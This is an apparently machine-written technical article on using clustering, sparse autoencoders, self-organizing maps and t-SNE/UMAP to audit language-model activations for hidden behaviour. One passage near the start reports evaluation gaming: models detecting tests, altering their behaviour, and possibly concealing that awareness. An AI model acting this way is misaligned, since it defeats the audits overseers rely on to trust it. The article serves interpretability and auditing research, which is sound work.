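# Clustering and sparse dictionary learning as tools for auditing model internals

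## What an open-ended audit of a model's internals looks for

Clustering and sparse dictionary learning are two families of statistical methods for finding structure in unlabelled data. Researchers who audit AI models apply them to the numbers a neural network computes while it processes text or images, to find unwanted behaviour or knowledge whose form they cannot guess beforehand. Clustering groups similar patterns of numbers. Sparse dictionary learning, usually done with a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), describes each pattern as a sum of a few recurring parts.

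### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer in turn computes another list of the same length and adds it to the current one, so the list after layer i is xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (output of layer i). Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) analysed the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in these terms.

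Suppose a model represented each token as a list of only three numbers. In the flattering French phrase "Quelle question brillante", the token for the last word might start out as (2, 0, 1). An attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, adds (1, 2, 0). A feed-forward layer, which works on one token at a time, adds (1, 0, 1). The total, (4, 2, 2), is the token's activation at that layer. The same word in a sarcastic sentence would probably end up with different numbers. Real lists are much longer. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that appears often in this research, has 2,304 numbers in each list and 26 blocks of layers, so recording one list per token per block for a hundred-token passage yields 2,600 activations.

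An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Similar activations then lie close together, and a property of the text can correspond to a direction. A concept here is a property that a person can name, such as "French text" or "flattery", and a feature is whatever corresponds to that concept in the activations. *Talking Heads* examined two language models and found that early layers placed features in small sets of directions in the residual stream, where later layers read them. As Squires and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, a single coordinate typically mixes several interpretable properties, so the second number in the toy list probably doesn't represent flattery alone.

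### Searching without a named target

An auditor who already suspects flattery has a fairly direct way to test for it. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to Kim and colleagues, who collected examples of a concept and random counterexamples, trained a linear classifier to separate their activations, and took the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Someone has to choose the concept and collect the examples, which takes a lot of work. AxBench, a benchmark for this kind of detection, supplies 500 named concepts with examples. Each concept comes with 144 texts for building a detector, half of which contain the concept, and another 72 for scoring the detector.

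An open-ended audit looks for recurring structure in a model's internals "without specifying in advance what to look for" (Rumbelow, 2026, *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*). The auditor runs a large body of text through the model and records the activations at one or more layers. An algorithm reduces these activations to hundreds or thousands of groups or parts, each of which gets a label. The auditor then reads the labels to find anything that shouldn't be in the model.

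Suppose one group turns out to contain tokens from conversations in which the user mentions working for a particular company. This is only a lead, but the auditor can now name the concept and test it in the ordinary ways, by training a classifier for it, writing prompts that should trigger the suspected behaviour, or altering the activations and watching the output. The unsupervised step therefore only has to produce a list that includes the right concept and is short enough for a person to review. False leads waste time, but a concept missing from the list is a worse problem because the auditor can't tell that it is missing.

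Although the search is called unsupervised, someone still has to choose the texts, the layer and how finely to group the activations. If none of the texts triggers the hidden behaviour, there are no activations of it to find.

The case for examining a model's internals rests on the weakness of testing its behaviour. In evaluation gaming, a model works out that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that drew on interviews with 25 experts, describes this as a growing threat to audits. By December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) had reported, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening.

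Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, but their written output does not always show it. To measure this awareness, Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools review each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such an effect in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32 to 36% for three earlier models. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, expects the awareness to become harder to detect as more capable models get better at concealing it.

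How much this distorts behaviour is less clear. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective did. Correct and incorrect statements of the objective moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. So a model's guess about what the auditor wants seems to matter more than whether it suspects a test, and behavioural tests with an obvious purpose are probably the least trustworthy. Internal methods are not yet ready to replace behavioural tests, however. Taylor and colleagues call them a promising backstop but judge the more advanced ones too immature for broad safety-critical use.

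### One equation for several methods

Most of the methods in this field share a form. Fel and colleagues showed that the tools then in use for extracting concepts from image models all solve versions of one approximation problem, which for a single activation is

x ≈ Dz

Here x is the activation, and D is the dictionary, a matrix whose columns are vectors of the same length as x. The code z has one number per column, the amount of that column to use. A method chooses D, and a code for each activation in the sample, to make the total squared error, the sum of ‖x − Dz‖², as small as it can.

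Without further restrictions, the problem has no unique solution. For any invertible matrix M, replacing the dictionary D with DM and the codes z with M⁻¹z gives exactly the same reconstruction, but the new dictionary's vectors may look nothing like the originals. To narrow the choice, methods restrict z, and sometimes D as well, and they differ in the restrictions they use.

| Method | What z may contain | Condition on D |
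|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | a single 1, zeros elsewhere | none |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | any values, usually all non-zero | columns at right angles, each of length 1 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | zero or positive values | zero or positive values |
| Sparse autoencoder | a few non-zero values, which a network computes from x | none |

The toy activation (4, 2, 2) shows how sparse dictionary learning, k-means and PCA differ. Suppose a sparse dictionary contains (1, 0, 1) for French text, (1, 1, 0) for flattery, (0, 1, 1) for recipes and (0, 0, 1) for legal language. The code (2, 2, 0, 0) rebuilds the activation exactly, as two parts French and two parts flattery. In k-means, each column of D is a centroid, the mean of the activations in one group, and the code can select only one. If the nearest centroid is (4, 1, 2), the average of a group of French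 tokens, that centroid becomes the reconstruction and part of the flattery signal is lost. To keep it, k-means would need a separate group for flattering French. PCA could rebuild the point exactly from three perpendicular vectors, but nothing in the method makes any of them correspond to a concept.

Fel and colleagues measured how much the restrictions increase reconstruction error in a late layer of three image classifiers, using 16,000 images from each of ten classes. For EfficientNetV2, the relative reconstruction error was 0.60 with PCA, 0.63 with NMF and 0.72 with k-means. This order is expected, since PCA has the smallest possible squared error for a given number of columns. The PCA codes contained no zeros, while the NMF codes were 68% zeros and the k-means codes were 95% zeros.

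Low reconstruction error is not an auditor's main goal, though. PCA looks for the directions in which the data vary most, and Fel and colleagues observe that it may rank the concept "dog's head" as unimportant for pictures of dogs, because every picture has one. For the same reason, PCA could miss an unwanted trait that is active on every token of the sample. K-means reconstructs each activation as a centroid, which stays close to activations the model really produces, but it allows only one concept per activation. NMF was the favourite of the three in 2023, because its parts add up without cancelling and people found them easy to interpret. In its standard form, NMF needs activations without negative numbers, but the residual stream of a language model contains them.

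Each restriction also involves an assumption about how concepts occur. Squires and Ravikumar treat concepts as hidden variables that generate the activations, and ask under which assumptions the activations determine the concepts. Often they do not, because two different sets of concepts can generate exactly the same distribution of activations. In that case, no amount of data will show which set is right.

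SAE dictionaries usually have more vectors than the activations have dimensions because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with others, and a strong value on one produces a false reading, or interference, on its neighbours. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours in two dimensions. Each colour has an arrow, the arrows are 120 degrees apart, and a colour's reading is the extent of the activation along its arrow. When only red is on, at strength 1, red reads 1 while green and blue read −0.5, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the correct values. When red and green are both on, each reads only 0.5. When all three are on, the arrows cancel and every colour reads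 0. The arrangement therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained for *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the number of features stored grew as the features became sparser. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the same trade-off, in which suppressing interference also shrinks the values. Elhage and colleagues hypothesised that large networks also use superposition. If they do, a code with a few non-zero entries is the natural way to read them, at least for features that are single directions.

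### How a group or a part gets its name

People have to add labels such as "flattery" to the columns of D afterwards, and they usually follow the same procedure for both families. The auditor runs text through the model and ranks the tokens. For an SAE, the ranking depends on how strongly one of its learned units (a latent) responds, and for a cluster, on how close the activation is to the centre. Someone then reads the top ten or twenty tokens in context and writes down what they have in common. Fel and colleagues did the equivalent for images by showing the crops with the highest coefficient for each concept. Rumbelow also uses the logit lens, which passes a vector through the model's output stage to see which words it makes more likely.

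Because there are thousands of items to label, a language model generally does the labeling. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI established the usual method in 2023 in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They gave GPT-4 the passages on which a neuron in the older GPT-2 was most active and had it write an explanation of the neuron. They then had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activity on text from the explanation alone, and scored the explanation by how closely the predictions matched the actual activity. Typical labels of this kind are "references to debugging processes and tools" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts", both from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models.

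The ranking is the weak point, because a label that fits the top examples may fit the rest badly. If a latent responds to 100,000 tokens, the top twenty are 0.02% of them. AxBench gives some idea of the size of the problem, because it took its 500 concepts from Gemma Scope labels. Rumbelow cites its scores for how well latents separate texts with and without a concept, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The latents with those labels averaged 0.755. When researchers ignored the labels and used example texts to pick the best latent for each concept, the average rose to 0.911. So for many concepts, the dictionary contained a better detector with a different label. An auditor who searches the labels for a worrying phrase, or skips a latent because its label is dull, is relying on the ranking more than on the algorithm before it.

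### From Elman to 2026

Clustering is the older of the two tools. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words. A recurrent network reads a sentence word by word and carries a memory forward. Elman then ran a hierarchical cluster analysis on the network's internal activations, and nouns and verbs fell into separate branches. The verbs divided further by whether they took an object, and the nouns into animate and inanimate, although Elman had never given the network these categories.

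Sparse coding grew out of the study of vision. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a dictionary to describe patches of natural photographs with few active elements. The learned elements were small oriented edges, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

For some years, researchers studying the internals of image classifiers tended to group and map activations. Ghorbani and colleagues used k-means to cluster the activations of image segments, which removed the need to collect examples of a concept by hand. In 2019, researchers at Google and OpenAI published the activation atlas. They laid out activations from a million images on a plane, divided it into a grid, and generated a synthetic picture for the average activation in each cell.

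In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and an Anthropic team led by Trenton Bricken trained SAEs on language models and obtained latents that people could interpret. SAEs became the standard tool for unsupervised discovery, and clustering received little attention until May 2026, when Rumbelow introduced Exemplar Partitioning. This method groups activations around real examples and needs roughly a thousandth of the tokens required to build a comparable SAE. Rumbelow compared the two methods on the same tasks to see how much of the usefulness of SAEs a more direct construction could provide.

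## How clustering divides activations into groups

In k-means, the most widely used clustering algorithm, the user chooses the number of groups in advance. In Exemplar Partitioning, the user instead sets a distance, which determines the number of groups. Both methods partition activation space into regions, and each activation belongs to exactly one region.

### K-means step by step

The aim of k-means is to place k centres so that the points lie as close to them as possible. For points x and centres c₁ to cₖ, the quantity to minimise is

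E = Σₓ minⱼ ‖x − cⱼ‖²

This is the squared distance from each point to its nearest centre, added up over all the points. No known algorithm finds the best centres quickly in every case, so most people use a procedure that Stuart Lloyd devised at Bell Labs in 1957:

1. Pick k starting centres, usually k of the points themselves.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of its group.
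4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes group.

Suppose activations had only two numbers each, and six tokens gave A = (1, 1), B = (1, 3), C = (4, 2), D = (8, 2), E = (11, 1) and F = (11, 3). By eye, A, B and C form one group and D, E and F another. Take k = 2 and a poor start, with both centres on the left, at A and C. The squared distance from B is 4 to A and 10 to C, so B joins A. The other three points are nearer to C. The groups are {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}, and the total error is 4 + 16 + 50 + 50 = 120.

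The update moves the left-hand centre to (1, 2) and the right-hand one to (8.5, 2), which cuts the error to 37. C's squared distance is now 9 from the left-hand centre and 20.25 from the right-hand one, so the next assignment moves C to the left-hand group. The centres then move to (2, 2) and (10, 2), the error falls to 16, and a further round changes nothing.

Neither step can raise the error. Assignment moves a point only to a nearer centre, and the mean of a group is the position with the smallest total squared distance to its members. For a group of m points with mean c, the total for any other position z is larger by exactly m‖z − c‖². In the example, moving the right-hand centre from C to (8.5, 2) reduced the error by 4 × 4.5² = 81. The points can be grouped in only finitely many ways, so the procedure must eventually stop.

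However, it may stop at a grouping that doesn't have the lowest error. For example, if the points are the corners of a long, thin rectangle, (0, 0), (0, 1), (10, 0) and (10, 1), and the centres start at the two left-hand corners, each right-hand corner joins the left-hand corner at the same height. The centres move to (5, 0) and (5, 1) and stay there, with an error of 100. Grouping the two left-hand corners together and the two right-hand corners together would give an error of 1.

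*k-means++* (Arthur and Vassilvitskii, 2006) reduced this risk by spreading out the starting centres. The first centre is a random point. Each later centre is also chosen at random, but with probability proportional to a point's squared distance from the nearest centre so far. In the rectangle, a plain random start has a 1 in 3 chance of picking two neighbouring corners. Under k-means++ the chance is 1 in 202, because the neighbouring corner has a weight of 1 and the far corners have weights of 100 and 101.

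Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved that the expected error with these starting centres is at most 8(ln k + 2) times the best possible error. This bound is loose, at about 49 times the best possible error for k = 64, but the practical gains were large. On 10,000 synthetic points in 25 well-separated groups, the average error over 20 runs was 15.8, compared with 48,050 for random starts. The best of the 20 random starts had an error above 25,000. Random starts tend to leave two real groups sharing one centre, and later rounds can't split them.

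Someone still has to choose k. The lowest possible error falls as k grows and reaches zero when every point has its own centre, so minimising the error alone is not a useful way to choose it. A common rule is to plot the error against k and look for an elbow, the value after which extra centres reduce the error much less. For the six points, the lowest error is 112 with one centre, 16 with two, 10 with three and 4 with four, so the elbow is at two. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) chose k this way for clustering model activations, using 1,000 for single tokens and 50 for activations that summarise a whole input.

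*Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (Schubert, 2022) argues that this rule for choosing k has so little theoretical support that reviewers should reject conclusions that rest on it. K-means returns exactly k groups whatever the data look like, which Schubert says gives a false impression of success. An auditor who asks for 1,000 groups will get 1,000, so k is better understood as the auditor's choice of how much detail to see than as a count of the concepts in the model.

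### Centring and normalising

Before clustering, researchers usually adjust the activations in two ways because of how they measure similarity. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measured from the origin. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B would have a cosine of zero, give or take about 0.02. Real activations are much more alike. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.75 between random text activations in the middle layers of UniAR, a text-and-image model. Even between text and image activations, the average was 0.65.

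The cause is a large offset that all the activations share. The vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions, so their cosine is −1. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (9, 10), whose cosine is 0.995. Their difference is unchanged, but they now lie in almost the same direction from the origin. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, compare this to a distant galaxy, whose stars look close together from Earth even when they are far apart.

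Centring subtracts the mean activation from every point, which removes the offset. When Brzozowski and Chung ran k-means on activations from Pythia-160m, a small language model, the average cosine between centroids was 0.362 without centring and 0.002 with it. The drop was nearly the same for DinoV2, an image model. The outputs of individual attention heads in GPT-2 also share an offset, which *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) subtracts before comparing the outputs.

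Normalising then divides each centred activation by its length, so every point lies at distance 1 from the origin. The squared distance between two such points is 2 − 2 × the cosine of the angle between them, so k-means, which groups points by distance, groups them by angle. Centring alone would not change the groups, because moving every point by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged. But normalising without centring would crowd the points into a small patch of the sphere, because their shared offset would account for most of each point's direction.

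Rumbelow compares angles because researchers commonly assume that features are directions, in which case the length of an activation shouldn't determine its group. The drawback is that normalising discards length, so a weak activation at (1, 1) and a strong one at (5, 5) become the same point. Rumbelow lists a comparison with other distance measures as future work.

### A tree of regions in a chat model

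In 2026 a researcher applied k-means in this way to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba. The researcher sampled 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, dropped the short ones, and cut the rest to 512 tokens. Recording the layer-20 activation of every token except the first in each document gave nearly 25 million activations. The researcher built the regions from a random million of these, centred and normalised.

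The researcher created the top level of 64 regions using ordinary k-means, then split each region in two by running k-means with k = 2 on its members. Five rounds of splitting increased the number of regions from 64 to 2,048. Finally, the researcher assigned each of the 25 million activations to the nearest of the 2,048 centroids.

The resulting tree needs fewer comparisons than flat k-means. In each round, flat k-means with 2,048 centres compares every point with all of them, while the tree needs 64 comparisons per point at the top and two at each level below. A reader can also start with the 64 large regions and open only the branches that look interesting. However, later splits can't reunite activations that an earlier one separated, because each split works only on the members of one region.

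Even the 64 top-level regions had recognisable themes. The six that the researcher describes contained adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. The noun region's first split separated physical things from social and abstract ones, and the next produced regions for objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Grammatical distinctions appeared lower down, where several of the 2,048 regions corresponded to the word "in". One held the word after a verb, another at the start of a sentence, and a third in medical text. Searching for consecutive tokens from the regions for "was" or "were", then verbs of inauguration, then "in" returned passages of exactly that form.

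The hierarchy sometimes failed. The verb region did not split into meaningful kinds of verb, and "is", "was", "are" and "be" appeared on both sides of its first split. Some other splits put the same tokens on both sides or collapsed onto a single word. These failures aren't very surprising, because k-means with k = 2 has to return two parts even if a region has three natural parts or none, and it cuts where that most reduces squared distance. If the biggest differences among verb activations came from the topic of the surrounding text, for example, forms of "to be" would land on both sides.

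The researcher describes only a small part of the tree, but a language-model judge could usually tell a region's examples from a random mixture.

### Leader clustering and Exemplar Partitioning

K-means goes over the same stored activations many times, which becomes impractical with billions of them. Leader clustering needs only one pass. Each new point joins the group of the nearest existing leader if that leader is within a fixed distance limit, and otherwise becomes the leader of a new group. If the six points from earlier are processed in order from A to F with a limit of 4, A becomes a leader, and B and C join it. D is about 7 away from A, so it becomes a second leader, and E and F join D. K-means found the same two groups. With a limit of 2.5, C and E also become leaders, making four groups.

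Exemplar Partitioning applies leader clustering to centred and normalised activations, and calls the leaders exemplars. To set the distance threshold θₚ, Rumbelow measures the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between all pairs of activations in each batch of a calibration sample. The user picks a percentile p, and θₚ is the distance within which p per cent of a batch's pairs fall, averaged over the batches. At p = 10, one random pair in ten is within the threshold.

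The same sample supplies a fixed centre, μ. It points in the average direction of the sampled activations, and its length is their average extent along that direction. Each activation a then becomes (a − μ)/‖a − μ‖. Text runs through the model in batches of 128 passages of 128 tokens, or 16,384 activations at a time, and each batch goes through four steps:

1. Centre and normalise every activation.
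2. Find the nearest exemplar for each one. If it is within θₚ, the activation joins that exemplar's region.
3. Run leader clustering on the activations that joined nothing. Each leader becomes the exemplar of a new region and never moves.
4. Stop if the whole batch opened no new region.

An empty batch doesn't prove the map is complete. Suppose one activation in 20,000 lay outside every existing region. If activations were independent, 44% of batches would contain none of these, and construction could easily stop there. The next million tokens would then include about 50 that should have opened regions. Rumbelow did not tune the stopping rule and describes it as applying only to the text seen so far.

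One-pass clustering usually represents each group by a running mean of its members. Rumbelow found that this often produced massive regions that absorbed most of the stream, so the exemplars stay fixed instead. For example, suppose the threshold is 3 and points on a line arrive at 0, 3, 4.5 and 5.5. The first point opens a region, and the second joins it and moves the mean to 1.5. The point at 4.5 is now close enough to join, which moves the mean to 2.5 and lets 5.5 join too. The mean ends at 3.25, so the region would no longer accept a point at 0, where it began. With a fixed exemplar at 0, the point at 4.5 would have opened a second region.

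With many dimensions, the drift reinforces itself. Averaging cancels what is peculiar to each member, so the mean of a growing region moves towards the mean of all the data, which is relatively close to almost every point, and the region gains still more members. *GICDM* (2026) works out the geometry for a standard Gaussian cloud, an idealised round distribution. In d dimensions, nearly all the points lie about √d from the centre and at nearly right angles to one another. With 2,304 dimensions, a typical point would be about 48 from the centre but about 68 from any other point. It would therefore be closer to a region whose mean had drifted to the centre than to almost any region with only a few members. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) describes the same effect for single points, where one slightly closer to the mean than the rest becomes the nearest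 neighbour of many others without resembling them. These calculations use straight-line distances, whereas Exemplar Partitioning uses angles, so they explain the tendency but not its exact size.

A fixed exemplar is also easier to interpret, because it is a real activation from a known passage, while a mean may be a point the model never produces. However, the order of the text determines which activations become exemplars, so processing the text in a different order gives somewhat different regions.

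The number of regions follows from the threshold, since smaller regions mean that more are needed to cover the same activations. Rumbelow built these dictionaries from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Percentile p | Regions | Tokens before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 203 | 344,064 |
| 8 | 325 | 475,136 |
| 4 | 1,193 | 1,015,808 |
| 2 | 5,129 | 5,029,888 |
| 1 | 20,295 | 15,089,664 |

Going from the tenth percentile to the first multiplies the number of regions by 100. Even at p = 10, there are more than ten regions, although an average activation has a tenth of the others within the threshold distance. This is because activations in crowded areas raise that average, while covering those in sparse areas requires separate exemplars.

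The same percentile can give very different totals in other layers or models. At p = 1, layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B produced 5,796 regions. The total also varies with the kind of text. With thresholds calibrated on the Pile at p = 8, chat transcripts filled 58 regions at layer 4 and 89 at layer 20, while computer code filled 44 and 42. Rumbelow suggests that the totals may reflect how many distinct regions the model uses for a kind of text rather than how complex the text is. Shorter passages also produce smaller batches, which are more likely to open no new region and so end the construction early.

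### What an auditor reads off the regions

For each region, Exemplar Partitioning stores the exemplar, the prompt that produced it, and the mean, number and spread of the region's members. One measure of spread is coherence, the length of the mean of the members' normalised activations. It is 1 if all the members point the same way, 0.71 for two members at right angles and 0 for two opposite ones. A large region with low coherence is probably a mixture that no single label will fit. At a minute per region, reading a 203-region dictionary would take about three and a half hours, and reading the 20,295-region one would take about 340 hours.

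An auditor studying a single activation can list the examples closest to it instead of dividing activations into regions. *Mechanistic interpretability through clustering* applies this method to a small transformer trained on four-digit addition and finds separate steps for selecting digits and handling the carry.

Examples show what the members of a region have in common, but not whether the model uses it. To test this, the researcher who built the Qwen tree replaced the activation of a prompt's last token with one that pointed towards a chosen centroid. One prompt ended with "import java", the start of a line of code, and the centroid came from a region for the token "org" in similar lines. The unaltered model continued with packages from the java family, while the altered one switched to packages whose names begin with "org". In another test, the centroid of a region for full stops made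 the model begin a new sentence in the middle of an old one. These two selected examples show that a centroid can change what the model writes, but not how often this works.

A region's label describes a whole activation, which limits how an auditor can combine labels. Exemplar Partitioning can return the nearest region, the few nearest, or the distance to every exemplar, but a token near both region A and region B may not be a combination of the two. Suppose an activation had four numbers, for French, English, German and flattery. Let A's exemplar be flattering French, (1, 0, 0, 3), and B's be flattering English, (0, 1, 0, 3). A flattering German token at (0, 0, 1, 3) contains no French or English, but it has a cosine of 0.9 with both exemplars because all three share a lot of flattery.

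An activation's distances to the other regions also carry some information. Rumbelow gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "40 (blue) red", with three possible colours, and clustered the activations of the final token. A coarse threshold produced three regions, one for each final colour. The nearest region always matched the final colour, the second nearest matched the colour in brackets, and the third matched the missing colour. However, the distances did not measure how much red and how much blue each activation contained. A finer threshold produced a region for each ordered pair, such as blue followed by red, but none for blue in brackets on its own. Recovering separate amounts requires a method that represents each activation as a sum of parts, such as a sparse autoencoder, or one with directions inside each region, such as a mixture of factor analysers.

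## How self-organizing maps and two-dimensional plots are made and misread

K-means and Exemplar Partitioning return their regions in no meaningful order, so an auditor can't use region 12 to predict what is in region 13. Self-organizing maps, t-SNE and UMAP place similar activations near each other, usually in two dimensions, so that a person can view the whole set at once. A two-dimensional plot can't preserve all the distances between points that have thousands of coordinates, so each method preserves some relationships and distorts others. Readers can easily assume that a plot preserves them all.

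### Self-organizing maps

Teuvo Kohonen introduced the self-organizing map (SOM) in 1982, and according to *A Survey on Recent Advances in Self-Organizing Maps* (2025) analysts in many fields still use it. The map is a grid of units, say 10 by 10, and each unit has a weight vector with as many numbers as an activation. Training takes one activation x at a time:

1. Find the best-matching unit b, whose weight vector is closest to x.
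2. Move b's weight vector towards x, and move those of its neighbours on the grid by smaller amounts.
3. Slightly reduce the step size and the radius of the neighbourhood, then take the next activation.

For a unit r with weight vector wᵣ, the update is

wᵣ ← wᵣ + α h(r, b) (x − wᵣ), where h(r, b) = exp(−d(r, b)² / 2σ²)

Here α is the step size, d(r, b) is the distance between the two units on the grid, and σ is the radius. *Morpho-Spectral Projection Analysis (MSPA) for Plant Spectroscopy* (2026) uses this form, with α and σ both decaying exponentially.

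Suppose a row of three units has weight vectors (2, 2), (6, 2) and (10, 2), and the next input is the token F = (11, 3) from the k-means example. With α = 0.5 and σ = 1, the right-hand unit wins and moves halfway to F, to (10.5, 2.5). The middle unit moves 30% of the way, to about (7.5, 2.3), and the left-hand unit moves 7%. In k-means, F would affect only the nearest centre. Here, grid neighbours move together and end up with similar weight vectors, which gives the map its order. Once σ is close to zero, only the winner moves, and the procedure becomes k-means run one point at a time.

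Two numbers describe the quality of a finished map. The quantization error is the average distance from an activation to the weight vector of its best-matching unit. The topographic error is the share of activations whose best and second-best units are not neighbours on the grid. Suppose a row of three units has weights 0, 10 and 5, in that order. An input of 2 is closest to the unit at 0 and next closest to the unit at 5. Those units are two places apart, so the input counts towards the topographic error. Rearranging the row as 0, 5, 10 would remove this error and leave the quantization error unchanged.

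*GENIUS* (2025), a system that sets up physics simulations from written requests, used a 10 × 10 hexagonal map to lay out numerical representations of the requests. Its topographic error, the share of inputs whose best and second-best matching units are not neighbors, was 0.0373. The error would have been about 0.95 if the second-best units had been scattered at random over the grid, so the map was well ordered locally. But the error depends on only two units per input, so an auditor can't use it to check whether inputs in opposite corners of the map are really far apart.

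### Locating concepts in a network's layers

To find out where a network represents a concept, d'Aquin (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, trained a separate 15 × 15 map on the activations of each layer. Running the whole dataset through a map gives Q, the share of examples that land on each unit. Running only the examples of one concept gives P. The score is the relative entropy of P compared with Q:

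Σᵤ Pᵤ log(Pᵤ / Qᵤ)

The score is zero if the concept's examples are distributed like all the others. If half of them fell in an area that held 5% of the dataset, and the other half were distributed across the remaining area like the rest of the dataset, the score would be about 0.83.

The first network read short biographies of painters and predicted with 72.6% accuracy whether a major museum displayed their work. Nobody knew in advance where it represented any concept, so d'Aquin assumed that the two classes it had learned to separate, painters with and without work in a major museum, should become more distinct in layers closer to the output. Of four measures, only relative entropy rose consistently for both classes, with values between 0.039 and 0.52.

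"Painters from Florence" scored high in the last layer before the output, which could mean that the network used Florence as a shortcut. "Painters from Antwerp" scored high in the first layer, probably because their biographies use unusual words. Many of the highest-scoring concepts were places or personal attributes, such as "American women painters", rather than kinds of painting. In a second network, which estimated people's ages from photographs, ethnicity scored higher than gender on average, although d'Aquin notes that the ethnic groups in the photographs may have differed in age.

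Comparing concepts of different sizes is risky because a small group can score high just by being small. D'Aquin ranked every artistic movement with more than 20 painters, and 21 painters can occupy at most 21 of the 225 units. If painters in general filled the map evenly, 21 painters picked at random would score at least log(225/21), or about 2.4, which is far above the score of any museum class. Scoring random groups of the same size would show how much of a concept's score comes from its size.

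The bigger limitation for an open-ended audit is that d'Aquin needed a label for every concept and left finding unknown concepts on the map to future work.

Later maps of language models have tended to use other methods. *Topoformer* (2025) builds a spatial layout into the model during training. A layout formed, but its main dimensions were not easy to interpret. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (Nordfors, 2026) plots every neuron of 30 models, sorting the neurons in each layer by how much their activity reflects a text's language, its topic, or an abstract pattern such as a tipping point. Sorting always produces bands within a layer, but it does not determine how the strength of those bands changes with depth. Switching neurons off in Qwen3.8-27B gave better evidence. With about 4% of its neurons silenced, the model misnamed the tipping point in a text but still named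 the subject. Silencing the same number of random neurons did not change its answers. The published demonstrations cover 14 texts and four patterns, all chosen beforehand.

### What t-SNE and UMAP optimise

A SOM has a fixed number of places. The plotting method t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008, gives every activation its own dot and moves the dots until each one has roughly the right neighbours. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the formulas. For activations xᵢ and xⱼ, the method first computes

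p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

This is the share of point i's total weight that goes to point j. The shares add up to 1, and close neighbours get most of the weight. If three other points lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 and σᵢ is 1, their shares are 81%, 18% and 1%.

The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point. The three shares above have a perplexity of 1.7, meaning they are as spread out as an even split among 1.7 neighbours. The method widens or narrows σᵢ for each point until that point's shares have the chosen perplexity. It then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and divides by the number of points, n, to give each pair one affinity, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

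The affinity of two dots yᵢ and yⱼ on the page has a different formula:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

The similarity qᵢⱼ between two dots on the page falls off more slowly with distance than the similarity pᵢⱼ between the original points, which gives moderately distant points more room. The method then moves the dots to minimise Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ), the same relative entropy that d'Aquin used as a score. The penalty is heavier when close neighbours end up far apart than when distant points end up together, so the method gives priority to local neighbourhoods.

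UMAP, which Leland McInnes and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts by linking each point to its k nearest neighbours. The link from i to j has the weight

v(j|i) = exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ − ρᵢ) / sᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour and sᵢ is a scale that makes i's weights add up to log₂ k. The nearest neighbour therefore always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. UMAP merges the two directions into one weight, vᵢⱼ = v(j|i) + v(i|j) − v(j|i)v(i|j). On the page, the corresponding weight is wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + a‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²ᵇ), where a and b depend on how tightly the user wants the dots to pack. UMAP minimises the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights, which amounts to minimising

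Σ [vᵢⱼ log(vᵢⱼ / wᵢⱼ) + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log((1 − vᵢⱼ) / (1 − wᵢⱼ))]

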